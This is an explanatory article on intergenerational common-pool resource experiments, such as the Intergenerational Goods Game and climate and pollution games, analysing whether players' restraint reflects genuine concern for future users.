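# Intergenerational common-pool games and concern for future users

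## Games in which one group decides what the next receives

An intergenerational common-pool game is an experiment in which one group of players draws on a shared resource, and what it leaves determines what the next group gets. Economists and psychologists use such games to study how people treat those who come after them. Each group counts as a "generation", although its members are usually strangers whom the researchers recruit for a few minutes online or in a laboratory. Players in later generations, the group's successors, cannot bargain with the earlier group, vote in its decision, punish it or repay it. More recently, researchers have also put language-model agents into related resource simulations.

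The games grew out of an older problem with common-pool resources, which are stocks that several people can draw on and where each unit one person takes is gone for the others. A public good such as a radio broadcast is different because one listener leaves no less of it for the next. In *The Drama of the Commons*, Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) restate the dilemma that Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. If all users of a fishery or a forest hold back, the resource lasts. But a user who holds back while the neighbours do not loses the short-term gain, and the resource collapses anyway. They add that this reasoning assumes users care only for themselves and have no effective communication, trust or binding agreement among them. Many real commons do not fit those assumptions, and some of them have lasted.

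In an ordinary commons, a fisher who leaves fish in the water can hope for a share of next season's catch. In the intergenerational version, a different group fishes next season, so the present users give up part of their catch for people they will never meet. Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh (2004), in *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment*, point out that this also removes the remedies that had worked in earlier experiments. Two-way communication among all the generations is impossible, nobody can sanction a generation that is long past, and distant generations cannot play against each other repeatedly. But they argue that there is more room for altruism, because players know that their restraint helps every later generation.

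### The Intergenerational Goods Game

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Intergenerational Goods Game (IGG), the design that most later work builds on.

1. Five players form the first generation and face a pool of 100 units.
2. Each player independently takes between 0 and 20 units and keeps what they are worth in money.
3. The experimenters compare the total with a threshold, T, which all the players know in advance. T is the largest share of the pool that a generation can take without destroying it.
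4. If the total is at or below T, the pool refills to 100 units. If the total is above T, the pool stays empty for good, and the players of all later generations make no decision and earn nothing from the game.
5. A random draw settles whether there is a next generation at all. Five new players follow with probability δ, the continuation probability. Otherwise the game ends.

In the main version, T is 50% and δ is 0.8. An equal share of the 50 renewable units is 10, so a player shows restraint by taking 10 or fewer. The pool can be lost even when most players do this. In one quiz question that players had to answer before starting, the five extractions were 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17 units. Three players keep to their share, but the pool is lost because the total of 56 exceeds the 50 renewable units.

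The players were US residents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to a dollar more in the game, so a player who took 10 units gave up half the possible bonus. Later generations learned whether the previous group had sustained the pool, but not how many groups had come before them.

Suppose every generation takes 50 units. The expected number of generations is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 5 when δ is 0.8. The expected total is then 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250 units. If the first generation takes everything, the total is 100, however many generations follow. If the first generation takes 50 units and the second empties the pool, the expected total is 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. Sustained use yields more than immediate exhaustion whenever T/(1 − δ) is greater than 100, where T is the number of units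 each generation takes under sustained use.

Hauser and colleagues also varied T and δ, but only in groups that voted on their extraction. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) later combined a lower threshold with a lower chance of continuation. In all of these versions, sustained use is still better for the generations taken together, but by very different margins.

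| Version | T | δ | Units a player gives up by taking an equal share | Expected total under sustained use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues, main version | 50% | 0.8 | 10 | 250 |
| Lower δ | 50% | 0.7 | 10 | 167 |
| Lowest δ | 50% | 0.6 | 10 | 125 |
| Lower T | 40% | 0.8 | 12 | 200 |
| Lowest T | 30% | 0.8 | 14 | 150 |
| Balmford and colleagues | 40% | 0.7 | 12 | 133 |

A lower T means that players who show restraint give up more. A lower δ does not change how much they give up, but makes it less likely that anyone will be there to benefit. Hauser and colleagues call δ a discount factor and describe it as modelling how far the present generation values the next one. That description conflates the chance that successors will exist, which the experimenters set as δ, with how much a player cares about them. That concern is β, the weight a player gives to one unit in successors'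 hands relative to one unit of their own. A player with a β of zero will take 20 units at any value of δ.

Even slight concern for successors can make restraint worthwhile if a player's choice is pivotal, meaning that it changes whether the pool survives. If the other four players take 10 units each, the fifth player's choice between 10 and 20 is pivotal. Taking 20 brings the player 10 extra units, while taking 10 leaves successors an expected 200 units if they also sustain the pool, or 80 if the next generation empties it. A player otherwise interested only in money should therefore take 10 if β is above 0.05 in the first case, or above 0.125 in the second. But if the other four have already taken a total of 60 units, no value of β makes restraint useful.

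When the pool is full, each player earns exactly what he or she extracts, regardless of what others in the same group take. Even if all five take the maximum of 20 units, the pool can cover the total of 100. Each player therefore earns the most by taking 20.

The single-generation game of Fischer and colleagues shows how an ordinary commons differs from the IGG. Three players each choose how much effort to put into exploiting a resource. Their joint return rises until total effort reaches 9 and then falls, and each player receives a share in proportion to their effort. If each chooses 3, the group does as well as it can, and each player's return is 1.8 times the stock. If one player goes up to 6, that player's return rises to 2.25 and the other two drop to 1.125. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing course alone, all three choose 6 and each receives 0.9, half of what they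 would get if all chose 3. A selfish player therefore has good reason to want the others to hold back, and would even accept a rule that bound everyone to 3. A selfish player in the IGG has no such reason, because restraint there is, as Balmford and colleagues put it, never privately beneficial.

In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) compared generations of one player with generations of three, using a pool of 60 units with a threshold of 30. They describe the three-player version as containing a second dilemma, between each player's self-interest and the interest of the present group. These interests don't conflict financially, because each player can take 20 units and the three together earn the most by taking all 60. A conflict arises only if some players want the pool to survive or mind earning less than the others.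 One player's sacrifice can then fail to preserve the pool because the others take too much.

Other studies keep the threshold but change other rules. In Lohse and Waichman (2020), *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, players give instead of taking. Each of three players receives €10, and unless the group contributes at least €15 in total, all later groups earn nothing. The contributions bring no money to anyone in the present group, so the incentives match those of an IGG with T at 50%. *Inhibition of the right dlPFC by theta burst stimulation does not alter sustainable decision-making* (2019), a brain-stimulation experiment, uses a fishing game with a milder penalty. Four players can each take up to 20 fish, and a total above 36 cuts the next group's payoff by 80% rather than eliminating it. A total above 68 also cuts the players' own payoff by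 80%. If all four take the maximum, each ends up with the value of only 4 fish, so the game also includes an ordinary commons dilemma within the present group.

### Stocks that grow

In the other main form, the stock grows at some rate, users take from it, and the next group receives what is left, with no automatic refill.

In *When money is not enough* (Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026), groups of four play ten rounds with a pool that starts at 100 units. In each round, each player takes 11% of the pool, 5% of it, or nothing, and the rest grows by 30%. If all four take 5% in the first round, 80 units remain and grow to 104. If all four take 11%, 56 remain and grow to only about 73. After ten rounds of the same choices, the first group has about 148 units and the second about 4. In the sessions with successors, a new group inherits the pool if at least 20 units remain, and otherwise cannot play.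 The researchers chose 20 because a successor who takes 5% of it still gets one whole unit.

This limit is lenient. If two of the four players take 11% in every round and the other two keep to 5%, about 29 units are left at the end. In the IGG with T at 50%, by contrast, one player who takes 20 destroys the pool when the other four take their equal share of 10 each.

When a game lasts several rounds, a group can harvest in round four what it leaves in the pool in round three, so early restraint may serve only the group's own later harvests. Only what remains after round ten is unavailable to the players. Consistent with this, groups with neither successors nor a bonus for the 5% option tended to let the pool grow at first and deplete it later.

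Fischer and colleagues avoid this by letting each person decide only once. Their intergenerational version adds a stock, initially 183 units, to the three-player effort game. If the players' total effort is x, the next generation's stock in the slow-growth condition is the present stock multiplied by 1 − (x − 6)/24. In the fast-growth condition, 21 replaces the 6. At the selfish equilibrium, where x is 18, the slow stock halves every generation, from 183 to about 92, 46 and 23, while the fast stock grows by an eighth each time. Even a total effort of 9, which is best for the present group, shrinks the slow stock by an eighth.

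A large inheritance is thus poor evidence that predecessors were generous unless one also knows the growth rate. Players in this design also affect one another's earnings, so someone who takes less may be doing it for the two other players in their generation rather than for successors. To separate the two motives, Fischer and colleagues added a no-successor control, in which the present players face the same payoffs but every generation starts with 183 units.

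The two forms yield different kinds of data. In the IGG the inheritance is all or nothing. The next group receives nothing whether its predecessors take 51 units or 100, and it receives the same amount whether they take 50 or none. Survival rates therefore show how often groups stayed within the limit, but only the individual extractions show how far the other groups exceeded it. With a growing stock, each unit left behind adds to what the next group receives, but the final amount depends on the growth rate and, where there are several rounds, on when players extract, as well as on their restraint. Testori and Lo Iacono's game yields both a remainder and a yes-or-no result at a threshold of 20 units.

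### Survival and concern

The remaining stock is an unreliable measure of how much the players cared about the people after them, because at least four other things also affect it. A resource can survive without any concern for successors, or collapse despite a good deal of concern.

Players may preserve a stock because they expect to use it again themselves. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) deliberately created this incentive by giving players a 50% chance of receiving the resource in the next generation. Players who care about their successors may still take a lot because they expect their contemporaries to take too much, which is how Bayle and colleagues explain the collapses in their three-player groups. The decision rule can also change the outcome even when players' wishes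 stay the same. If three players want 10 units each and two want 20, they take 70 and destroy an IGG pool when each acts alone, but take 50 and save it when the median proposal binds all five. Some players may also not understand the rules or may fail to plan ahead; about a third of the people who read the simpler versions of Hauser and colleagues' instructions failed the first comprehension quiz.

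## When later users are outsiders and when they are the players themselves

A game can reveal concern for successors only if the successors are outsiders, which means that three conditions hold. What the present players take must change what their successors can earn. The successors must be unable to vote, speak to the present players or respond to them later. And no present player may gain from the successors' welfare, for example by returning to the pool or sharing in their earnings.

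The rule against present gains is easy to break without noticing. A simple test is to work out what a player would do if they cared only about their own earnings and foresaw all the consequences of each choice. If this selfish planner would leave something in the pool, restraint alone does not show concern, because self-interest is enough to explain it. In the IGG, the selfish planner takes 20 units, so players who take 10 must have some other motive.

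That motive need not be concern for successors. Players may want to follow a norm, do what they think the experimenters hope for, or avoid looking greedy. A small stake in the future can also make up for some, but not all, of the earnings players give up by taking less.

The test's result is clear when the same players return each round. A selfish planner has reason to spare the pool for later harvests, as in the ten-round game of Testori and Lo Iacono or in simulations where the same AI agents fish the same lake each month.

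With overlapping generations, whether a player will also be a later user depends on the player's age. Someone who uses the pool when young and again when old has a selfish reason to spare it when young, but not when old. If young and old players harvest together, the remaining stock reflects both the young players' self-interest and any concern the old players have for later users. Self-interest does not always protect the resource. *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2015) mentions an earlier experiment of this kind by Chermak and Krause, in which some groups used up the resource before the final period.

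Some experimenters, including Bayle and colleagues, ask players to choose for every position in the sequence before learning which one they hold. A selfish player still takes the maximum in each position, as long as each choice counts only if the player lands there. This would change if players had to pick a single rule for all generations. With three generations and equal odds of landing in each, a rule of 10 units per player yields 10 units for certain. A rule of 20 units destroys the pool at once, so it yields a one-in-three chance of 20, or 6.7 on average, and a selfish player would vote for the 10-unit rule.

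One's own children are the hardest case. A parent who expects the child's support in old age has a stake. If the parent expects nothing back but wants the child to do well, that is concern for one particular person, and it is little evidence of how the parent would treat a stranger. Chang and colleagues note that the public typically takes "future generations" to mean its own family and descendants. They also cite an early version of Fornwagner and Hauser (2022), *Climate action for (my) children*, among the evidence that people behave more sustainably when their own children are watching. But a parent may also want to look good to the child, which is a benefit in the present.

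### A 50% chance of coming back

To test the effect of a stake in the future, Chang and colleagues divided 430 students at the National University of Singapore into 86 groups of five, each with a pool of 100 points worth 50 Singapore cents apiece. As in the IGG, each player could take up to 20 points, and the pool refilled completely if the group took no more than 50. The penalty for overuse was milder than in the IGG, with the pool refilling to 70 points, and to 49 if the next users also took too much. Half the groups learned that they had a 50% chance of getting their pool back in the next part of the game, and the other half learned that they would not get it back.

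With the stake, 98 of 215 players (46%) took 10 points or fewer, compared with 78 of 215 (36%) without it. This difference wasn't nearly enough to save the pools, because all groups but one took too much.

Players' interest in their own future earnings doesn't quite explain the ten-point difference. Suppose one player's choice decides whether the pool refills to 100 points or to 70. By taking 10 instead of 20, that player gives up 10 points. If the group comes back and everyone takes as much as possible, each gets 20 points from a full pool but only 14 from the smaller one. At a 50% chance of return, the full pool is worth an extra 0.5 × 6 = 3 points. If the same chance recurs after every later part, the extra value is 3/(1 − 0.35), or about 4.6 points, where 0.35 is the chance of return (0.5) times the fraction of the pool that survives overuse (0.7). A selfish planner would therefore still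 take 20. The recurring chance of return would have to exceed about 77% before restraint earned the player more.

So the players who held back in the stake condition must have had some further reason, unless they misjudged the odds. The stake reduced what players lost by holding back, which may have swayed those who already had some wish to preserve the pool. But the extra restraint cannot count as extra concern for the successors, who were equally deserving in both conditions.

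Chang and colleagues also ran some sessions with the sounds of a busy cafeteria, some with nature sounds, and some in silence. In silence, the stake reduced extraction. With cafeteria chatter, players with a stake took more than players without one. This interaction between stake and sound was fairly clear in the group totals (p = 0.012) but weaker in the individual choices (p = 0.059). In groups without a stake, chatter reduced extraction compared with silence, although only the group totals showed this clearly. Nature sounds reduced it by about as much.

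The researchers suggest that the chatter made players feel that a crowd was sharing the pool. Players who hold back to profit later have less reason to do so if a crowd is likely to ruin the pool anyway, but players who want to behave decently can do so whatever happens to it. This is plausible, but the group always had five members, and the follow-up measures covered social values and attachment to nature rather than expectations about the pool. The explanation also implies that selfish players should react more strongly to the chatter than prosocial ones. The data showed a difference in that direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

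The same students then played a five-round version, in which they could take up to 4 points per round and saw the group's running total. Only 8% took 10 points or fewer in total (23 players with a stake and 12 without). About half of the groups had passed the limit by the third round, after which restraint could not save the pool.

In this experiment the stake changed who might benefit, but the pool passed to its next users in the next part of the game in either case. Impatience therefore cannot explain the difference.

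### The same decision-makers or new ones

Sherstyuk and colleagues compared players who stayed in the game with players who were replaced. Their game concerns pollution rather than a pool, but in both, what one group does reduces what the next can earn. Three players each choose between 1 and 11 tokens, which stand for emissions. A player's earnings in the current round are highest at 7 tokens, whatever the other two do. Each token adds 2 units of pollution, and every unit costs each player about 27 experimental dollars in the next round. Thirty per cent of the pollution carries over from one round to the next. After each round, there is a 3/4 chance of another, decided by a draw from a bingo cage.

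Choosing 7 tokens rather than 6 earns a player 26 experimental dollars in the current round, but the added pollution will cost each of the three players in later rounds an expected 52, or 156 in total. A selfish player who plans ahead therefore chooses 6 tokens if they will be one of those later players and 7 if they won't. All players' total earnings over time are highest if everyone chooses 4. Returning players can sustain this out of self-interest if each threatens to go back to 6 once somebody breaks the arrangement.

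The experiment had 162 participants in 15 independent chains of rounds, under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who plays the next round | What a player earns | Average tokens per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | The same three people | Own earnings in all rounds | 13.56 |
| Intergenerational, selfish | Three new people | Own earnings in one round | 18.00 |
| Intergenerational, long-sighted | Three new people | Own earnings plus those of all later players in the same role | 15.28 |

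The group total would be 12 if everyone did what is best for all rounds together, 18 if each player were selfish but would return, and 21 if each were selfish and would not return. The long-lived groups came close to 12, which is good for the resource. This isn't evidence of concern for others in the future, though, because these players were protecting their own later earnings.

The successors were outsiders only in the selfish intergenerational arrangement. Groups there averaged 18 tokens, three below the selfish prediction. This is some evidence of concern, but the sacrifice was small. Going from 7 tokens to 6 cost a player about 52 US cents and saved later players six times as much in expectation. A β above 1/6 is enough to justify that reduction, while going down to 5 requires a β above 1/2. If concern were the only motive, an average of 6 tokens per player would suggest a β between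 1/6 and 1/2.

Other motives are possible, however. All participants had first played at least six linked practice rounds, in which they saw present emissions hurt later earnings, and some may have carried a habit of restraint into the paid round. They also saw the choices and written advice of earlier groups. One participant advised others to stay at 5 or below to save future generations, while another advised them to get the most out of it now. But Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2014) report in *Other-regarding behavior under collective action* that, in a separate two-stage experiment, the players who went first often gave up earnings to avoid harming those who followed.

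Long-lived groups differed from selfish intergenerational ones in several ways. Long-lived groups played all their rounds in a single session, while each new generation came to a later session, so the successors were both different people and further away in time. Comparing the two intergenerational arrangements is cleaner because both brought in new people on the same kind of schedule, and only the long-sighted one paid players for their successors' earnings. Average emissions were lower with this payment, but the difference was marginal (p = 0.056), and the levels the chains were heading towards did not differ reliably. With four chains in one arrangement and five in the other, the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

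The long-sighted players had the same financial reasons for restraint as the long-lived ones, yet their chains settled at about 16 tokens rather than 12. Sherstyuk and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether other people, both now and later, would stick to a restrained plan. Their data also fit the explanation that long-sighted players were free-riding on the restraint they expected from others, rather than guarding against others' greed. Long-sighted players chose on average 0.4 tokens more than they expected others in their group to choose, whereas long-lived players chose slightly fewer than they expected of others.

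### Benefits that come later and benefits that go to others

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, measured how far delay weakens cooperation. Six players each received €40 and decided over ten rounds how much of it to pay into a climate account, which funded an advertising campaign about climate change. If the group paid in €120, it secured a further €45 per player; otherwise it had a 90% chance of losing that money. Successful players received the €45 the next day in one condition and seven weeks later in another. In the third condition, the money instead paid for planting oak trees that would take up carbon and provide wood for decades.

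| Condition | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid in per group |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

These figures come from the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), which presents the result as a gloomy sign for future generations. The closest oak-tree group reached €116, according to Jacquet's summary in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

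The next-day and seven-week conditions differed only in the delay. The players themselves benefited in both, so the drop from €108 to €83 is evidence about their patience, not their concern for anyone else. The effect of the delay is uncertain, because with ten groups per condition, a difference of three successes could easily be chance.

With the oak trees, the benefit came decades later instead of weeks later and went to a much larger number of people, none of them the players. It was also no longer in cash, as the Long Now Foundation notes in its account of the experiment. Most importantly, the players no longer had any money of their own to protect by contributing. An equal share of the target was €20. In a cash condition, a player whose €20 made the difference between success and failure saved an expected €40.50 of their own money, while in the tree condition the same contribution saved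 the player nothing. A selfish player in that position would therefore contribute in the cash condition but not in the tree condition, even if they were perfectly patient.

The drop from four successful groups to none therefore cannot show how much people discount the welfare of future generations. Measuring that would require one condition in which strangers received the €45 in cash the next day and another in which they received it after seven weeks. The result doesn't show complete indifference either, because the oak-tree groups still paid in €57 on average with no prospect of getting money back, although some players may have been giving to the advertising campaign rather than to the trees.

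Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, divide the reluctance to give to future people into temporal discounting, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and social discounting, a preference for benefits to people who are closer to oneself. They describe a 2008 experiment by Wade-Benzoni that varied the two independently. University staff in the United States received $7 and decided how much to leave to another participant, who would receive one and a half times that amount. The recipient was either a colleague at the same university or a student at a different one, and would take part either the same day or six months later. People left less when the recipient came later and when the recipient was more socially distant. The money they left always went to someone else, so the effect of the delay cannot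 come from participants losing their own stake in it.

Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the next-day and tree conditions with ten groups each in Australia. Cooperation was again high when players stood to receive the money and low when it went to trees. Ten more groups also played for trees, but the researchers interrupted their games three times with messages about the players' own deaths, the powerlessness of future generations and the sacrifices of earlier ones. Contributions recovered even though the payoffs and the delay were the same as before, so low giving to the future is evidently not fixed. But one message carried the caption "We have a responsibility to help powerless future generations", and players may have given more partly because they could easily tell what the researchers wanted.

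### Unlikely successors, impatience and low concern

The continuation probability δ is as easily mistaken for patience as for concern, because all three enter the decision in the same way. A pivotal player in the IGG gives up 10 units to leave 100 for the next generation, if there is one and it empties the pool. Let k stand for patience, the value today of a unit that somebody will receive at the later date, relative to a unit received now. The player should then hold back if

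100 × δ × k × β > 10.

Three quite different players can fail to meet this condition by the same margin.

| Reason for taking 20 units | δ | k | β | Value of preserving the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors are unlikely to exist | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 8 units |
| The player is impatient | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 8 units |
| The player cares little about successors | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 8 units |

All three take 20 units, so that choice doesn't distinguish them, but they would respond differently to changes in the game. The player with unlikely successors is perfectly patient and cares about them as much as about himself or herself, and would hold back if the experimenters raised δ to 0.8. The impatient player would hold back if the successors received their units at once. The player with little concern would take 20 units even if the successors were certain to exist and were waiting in the next room,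 because 100 × 0.1 only equals what the player would give up by holding back.

Sherstyuk and colleagues use a single quantity in their model for both the rate at which long-lived players discount their own later earnings and the weight that one generation gives to the next. In the laboratory, it is the 3/4 chance that a draw from the bingo cage leads to another round. This makes predictions easier to derive, but the same participant may be patient with money, indifferent to strangers and nervous about gambles. The researchers acknowledge that attitudes to risk may have affected their groups differently.

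If players can return, δ also affects their choices through self-interest. At a continuation probability of 3/4, the selfish long-lived player in the pollution game stops at 6 tokens because a seventh would reduce his or her own expected later earnings by 52 experimental dollars. At a probability of 1/4, this loss falls to about 15, less than the 26 that the token earns now, so the player chooses 7. The extra pollution would come from a change in the player's own prospects, not in his or her concern for others.

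## Whether people hold back because successors exist

Because players can have other motives for holding back, the most direct test of concern for successors is a no-successor control, in which nobody inherits what is left. Players who still hold back cannot be doing it for successors. If 50% of players hold back when there are successors and 35% do so when there are none, only the 15-percentage-point difference is evidence that successors matter.

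The comparison works only if the players' own earnings depend on their choices in the same way in both conditions. The oak-tree condition of Jacquet and colleagues doesn't meet this requirement, because it also took away the money that players could protect by contributing. Few controls do meet it. Testori and Lo Iacono point out that experimenters had rarely varied whether players knew of a later generation, so it was unclear how much of the cooperation in earlier studies had to do with the future.

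### A stock that grows slowly or quickly

Fischer and colleagues recruited students at the University of Bonn and analysed the choices of 144, with 48 in each of three conditions. Each student made a single choice, an effort level from 1 to 8, in a group of three whose other members sat elsewhere on campus. In two conditions, the next group inherited the stock, which grew slowly in one and quickly in the other. In the control condition, groups had no successors and each started with 183 units. The selfish equilibrium was an effort of 6 in all three conditions.

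The two growth rates help separate different ideas of what people owe to successors. Players who want to hand on exactly the stock they received would choose 2 under slow growth and 7 under fast growth. The 7 is more than a selfish player would choose. Players who only want successors to be no worse off would hold back under slow growth but would have no reason to under fast growth, where even selfish play leaves a larger stock than they received. Players who want successors to have more would hold back in both cases.

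| | Slow growth | Fast growth | No-successor control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort chosen | 5.42 | 4.38 | 5.27 |
| Average effort expected of each other player | 4.25 | 3.99 | 4.92 |
| Own effort minus effort expected of others | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Players chose 5.42 on average in the slow-growth condition and 5.27 in the control, where nobody stood to inherit anything. Both averages are below the selfish 6, so restraint in the slow-growth condition need not reflect concern for successors. The simplest explanation for the control players' restraint is that they were sparing the other two players in their own group. Fischer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions. Given the number of players and the spread of their choices, the study could have missed a true reduction of up to about 0.4, but is unlikely to have missed a larger one.

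Under fast growth, players chose 0.89 less than in the control, a significant difference. They therefore held back for successors who would have been better off than themselves anyway, but not for those whose stock was shrinking. Neither a wish to hand on an equal stock nor a wish to leave successors no worse off can explain this. A wish for successors to have more explains the fast-growth result but not the lack of effect under slow growth.

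Fischer and colleagues suggest that knowing how hard the resource is to sustain discourages people. They also mention that the decision sheets showed only increases in the next group's stock under fast growth and mostly decreases under slow growth, which may have affected how players saw their task. Another possible reason is that holding back achieves more when growth is fast. If the first group reduces its total effort by one unit, the next group inherits 183/24 (about 7.6) extra units under either growth rate. If later players behave selfishly, this extra stock then halves each generation under slow growth but grows by an eighth under fast growth. Over three later generations, it totals about 13 units under slow growth and 26 under fast growth. Players who cared about all later groups could therefore do about twice as much good with the same sacrifice when growth was fast, although they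 did not know how many groups would follow.

The players also guessed the combined effort of the other two people in their group and earned more for closer guesses. Players with successors expected more restraint from others than players in the control expected, though the evidence for this is weaker under slow growth. Their own choices were close to what they expected of others under fast growth, but under slow growth almost two-thirds chose a higher effort than they expected of the others. On average they predicted a combined effort of 8.5, while the actual figure was about 10.8.

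Players in the slow-growth condition seem to have thought that people should hold back because successors exist, but to have left most of the restraint to others. They had a financial reason to do so, since a selfish player's best choice of effort rises from 6 to 7 when the other two players' combined effort falls from 12 to 8. Players in the fast-growth condition faced the same temptation but mostly resisted it.

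### Pollution that another group inherits

*Inter-Generational Thoughtfulness in a Dynamic Public Good Experiment* (Spiller and Bolle, 2016) used a longer game and found that players polluted less when another group would inherit the pollution. Groups of four played for 15 periods. In each period, every player divided 20 lab dollars between a green sector, which paid 1.2 for each dollar invested, and a brown sector, which paid 2. Each dollar in the brown sector also added one unit of pollution, which cost each group member 1/16 of a lab dollar in that period and all later ones.

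The best investment changes as the game goes on because later pollution does less damage to the present group. A dollar in the brown sector always brings 0.8 more than one in the green sector. In period 3, the pollution it causes will cost the investor 13/16, or 0.81, by the end of the game, so even a selfish player invests in green. From period 4, that cost is 0.75 or less, and a selfish player switches to brown. For the four players together, green is better through period 12, and brown is better only in the last three periods.

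Spiller and Bolle compared 35 control groups, whose pollution disappeared when the game ended, with 22 groups whose pollution would pass to another group in a later session. Each unit left behind cost each of the four people who inherited it 1/16 of a lab dollar in each of their 15 periods, or 3.75 lab dollars in total for the group. The groups with successors ended with an average of 681 units of pollution, 14% less than the control groups' 791, and finished with 14% more money.

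Players who were thinking about successors therefore did better for themselves than players who were not, which weakens the result as evidence of sacrifice. Of the 110-unit difference in pollution, 88 units arose in the first 12 periods, when green investment also served the present group's joint interest. The mention of successors may have made players take a longer view or treat one another better, and either change would have benefited successors too.

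The last three periods give a cleaner test, because only successors then give the group as a whole a reason to invest in green.

| Period | Brown investment per player, no successors | Brown investment per player, with successors | What the present group gains from one more dollar in brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 16.6 | 14.0 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 0.55 |

In periods 13 and 14, players with successors invested clearly less in brown, which suggests that they gave up something for the people who came next. Part of the difference may be habit, since Spiller and Bolle found that players tended to repeat their previous investment. In period 15, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In that period, a dollar in brown brought the player a net gain of about 0.74 and cost successors 3.75, so any player with a β above 0.2 should have preferred green.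 Yet the average player put almost 80% of the money into brown.

Groups can also hold back for reasons that have little to do with successors. In the same experiment, some groups without successors chatted for 20 minutes between their first and second games. They ended the second game with 292 units of pollution, compared with 765 in groups that also had no successors but replayed the game without chatting.

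Spiller and Bolle offer two reasons why they found an effect when Fischer and colleagues, in their main condition, did not. Their players knew that another group would follow, whereas the Bonn students knew only that they were in a chain of unknown length and might be in its last group. Their players also had 15 periods to think about the consequences, rather than a single choice. Two other differences may matter. In most periods of the pollution game, restraint paid off for the group itself, and the instructions mentioned an "environmentally friendly" sector and a pollutant in the atmosphere. The control groups read the same words, but mentioning people who will inherit the pollution may affect players more when the game is described this way. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive.

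### Ten rounds with and without heirs

Testori and Lo Iacono ran by far the largest of these comparisons. Their first study had 1,167 US participants in 309 groups, recruited online through Mechanical Turk. They then repeated the procedure with 1,093 participants in 288 groups, recruited through Prolific. Some groups learned that a new group would inherit their pool if at least 20 units remained, while others were told nothing about successors. The researchers also offered some groups in each condition a bonus for taking the 5% option.

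If all four players always take 5%, the pool grows by 4% a round and each player collects about 60 units over the ten rounds. If all four always take 11%, the pool shrinks by about 27% a round and each player collects only 39. Even so, a selfish player who expects the others to take 11% should do the same, because that player will later get back at most about 0.53 units for each unit left in the pool.

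Groups that cooperate can earn far more than 60 units each by letting the pool grow first. If everyone takes nothing for seven rounds and 11% in each of the last three, the pool grows to about 627 units and each player collects about 156, although the researchers capped earnings at $11. About 242 units remain at the end, twelve times what successors need to play. Even if everyone takes nothing for only three rounds and 11% in each of the next seven, about 24 units remain, which is still enough for successors to play. A group can therefore leave enough for its successors without considering them.

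The groups with neither successors nor a bonus partly followed such a plan, letting the pool grow before depleting it. In the early rounds, their members were more likely than players in any other condition to take nothing, so these groups would have looked the most considerate if the game had ended then.

The order of the choices does not affect the final stock, because players always take a percentage of whatever is there. It affects only how much the players collect. A player who takes nothing for seven rounds and then 11% for three collects 156 units and leaves 242. Reversing the order leaves the same 242 units, but the player collects only 25. Groups with successors differ from the control in how much they take over all ten rounds.

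The following table compares each condition with the groups that had neither successors nor a bonus. It shows the difference, in percentage points, in the share of groups that ended with at least 20 units.

| Condition | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successors only | +21.6 | +21.2 |
| Bonus only | +1.6 | +13.7 |
| Successors and bonus | +25.0 | +27.3 |

The effect of successors was almost the same in both studies and is unlikely to be due to chance in either. Testori and Lo Iacono had not expected this, as they predicted that only successors and a monetary bonus together would help pools survive. Adding the bonus to the condition with successors raised the share of surviving pools by only 3 to 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

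The bonus alone did not significantly raise survival in either study. It added a third to the earnings from the 5% option, bringing them to 6.67% of the pool, still well below the 11% from the most harmful option. The bonus made players choose the 5% option more often, by about as much as the existence of successors did. The results do not rule out an effect on survival, since the second study's estimate of 13.7 points is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of almost 30 points.

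### A threshold as a goal

The groups with successors also had a visible target. Testori and Lo Iacono reminded them of the 20-unit threshold and showed them after every round whether they were above it. The control groups had no such target, and nothing happened if their pool fell below 20. People often work towards a goal just because they can see it, so some of the 21 points may come from the target rather than from concern for successors.

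In the first study, players with only successors and players with only the bonus used the three options in similar proportions. Those with successors took nothing 3.4 percentage points more often, and took 5% and 11% slightly less often. By simple arithmetic, this should leave a typical group with a final pool only about 15% larger, which would lift it over the threshold only if it would otherwise have ended with between 17 and 20 units. Yet the share of groups above the threshold differed by 20 percentage points. One likely explanation is that groups with successors watched the threshold and took less when the pool came close to it.

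Stopping just above 20 units fits poorly with concern for what successors earn. A new group that inherits 20 units and takes 5% each in every round collects 12 units per player, while one that inherits 100 collects 60. Players who care about their successors' earnings should therefore want to leave much more than the minimum, while those who only want to avoid being the group that ended the game have no reason to leave more.

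An additional control could settle whether people hold back because they have successors or because they were given a target. The experimenters would ask some groups to keep at least 20 units in the pool and give them the same reminders, but nobody would inherit the pool. If these groups did as well as those with successors, the target would explain the result. If they ignored it, groups with successors must follow the target because someone will benefit. A further condition with successors but no reminders would show whether people think of successors without prompting.

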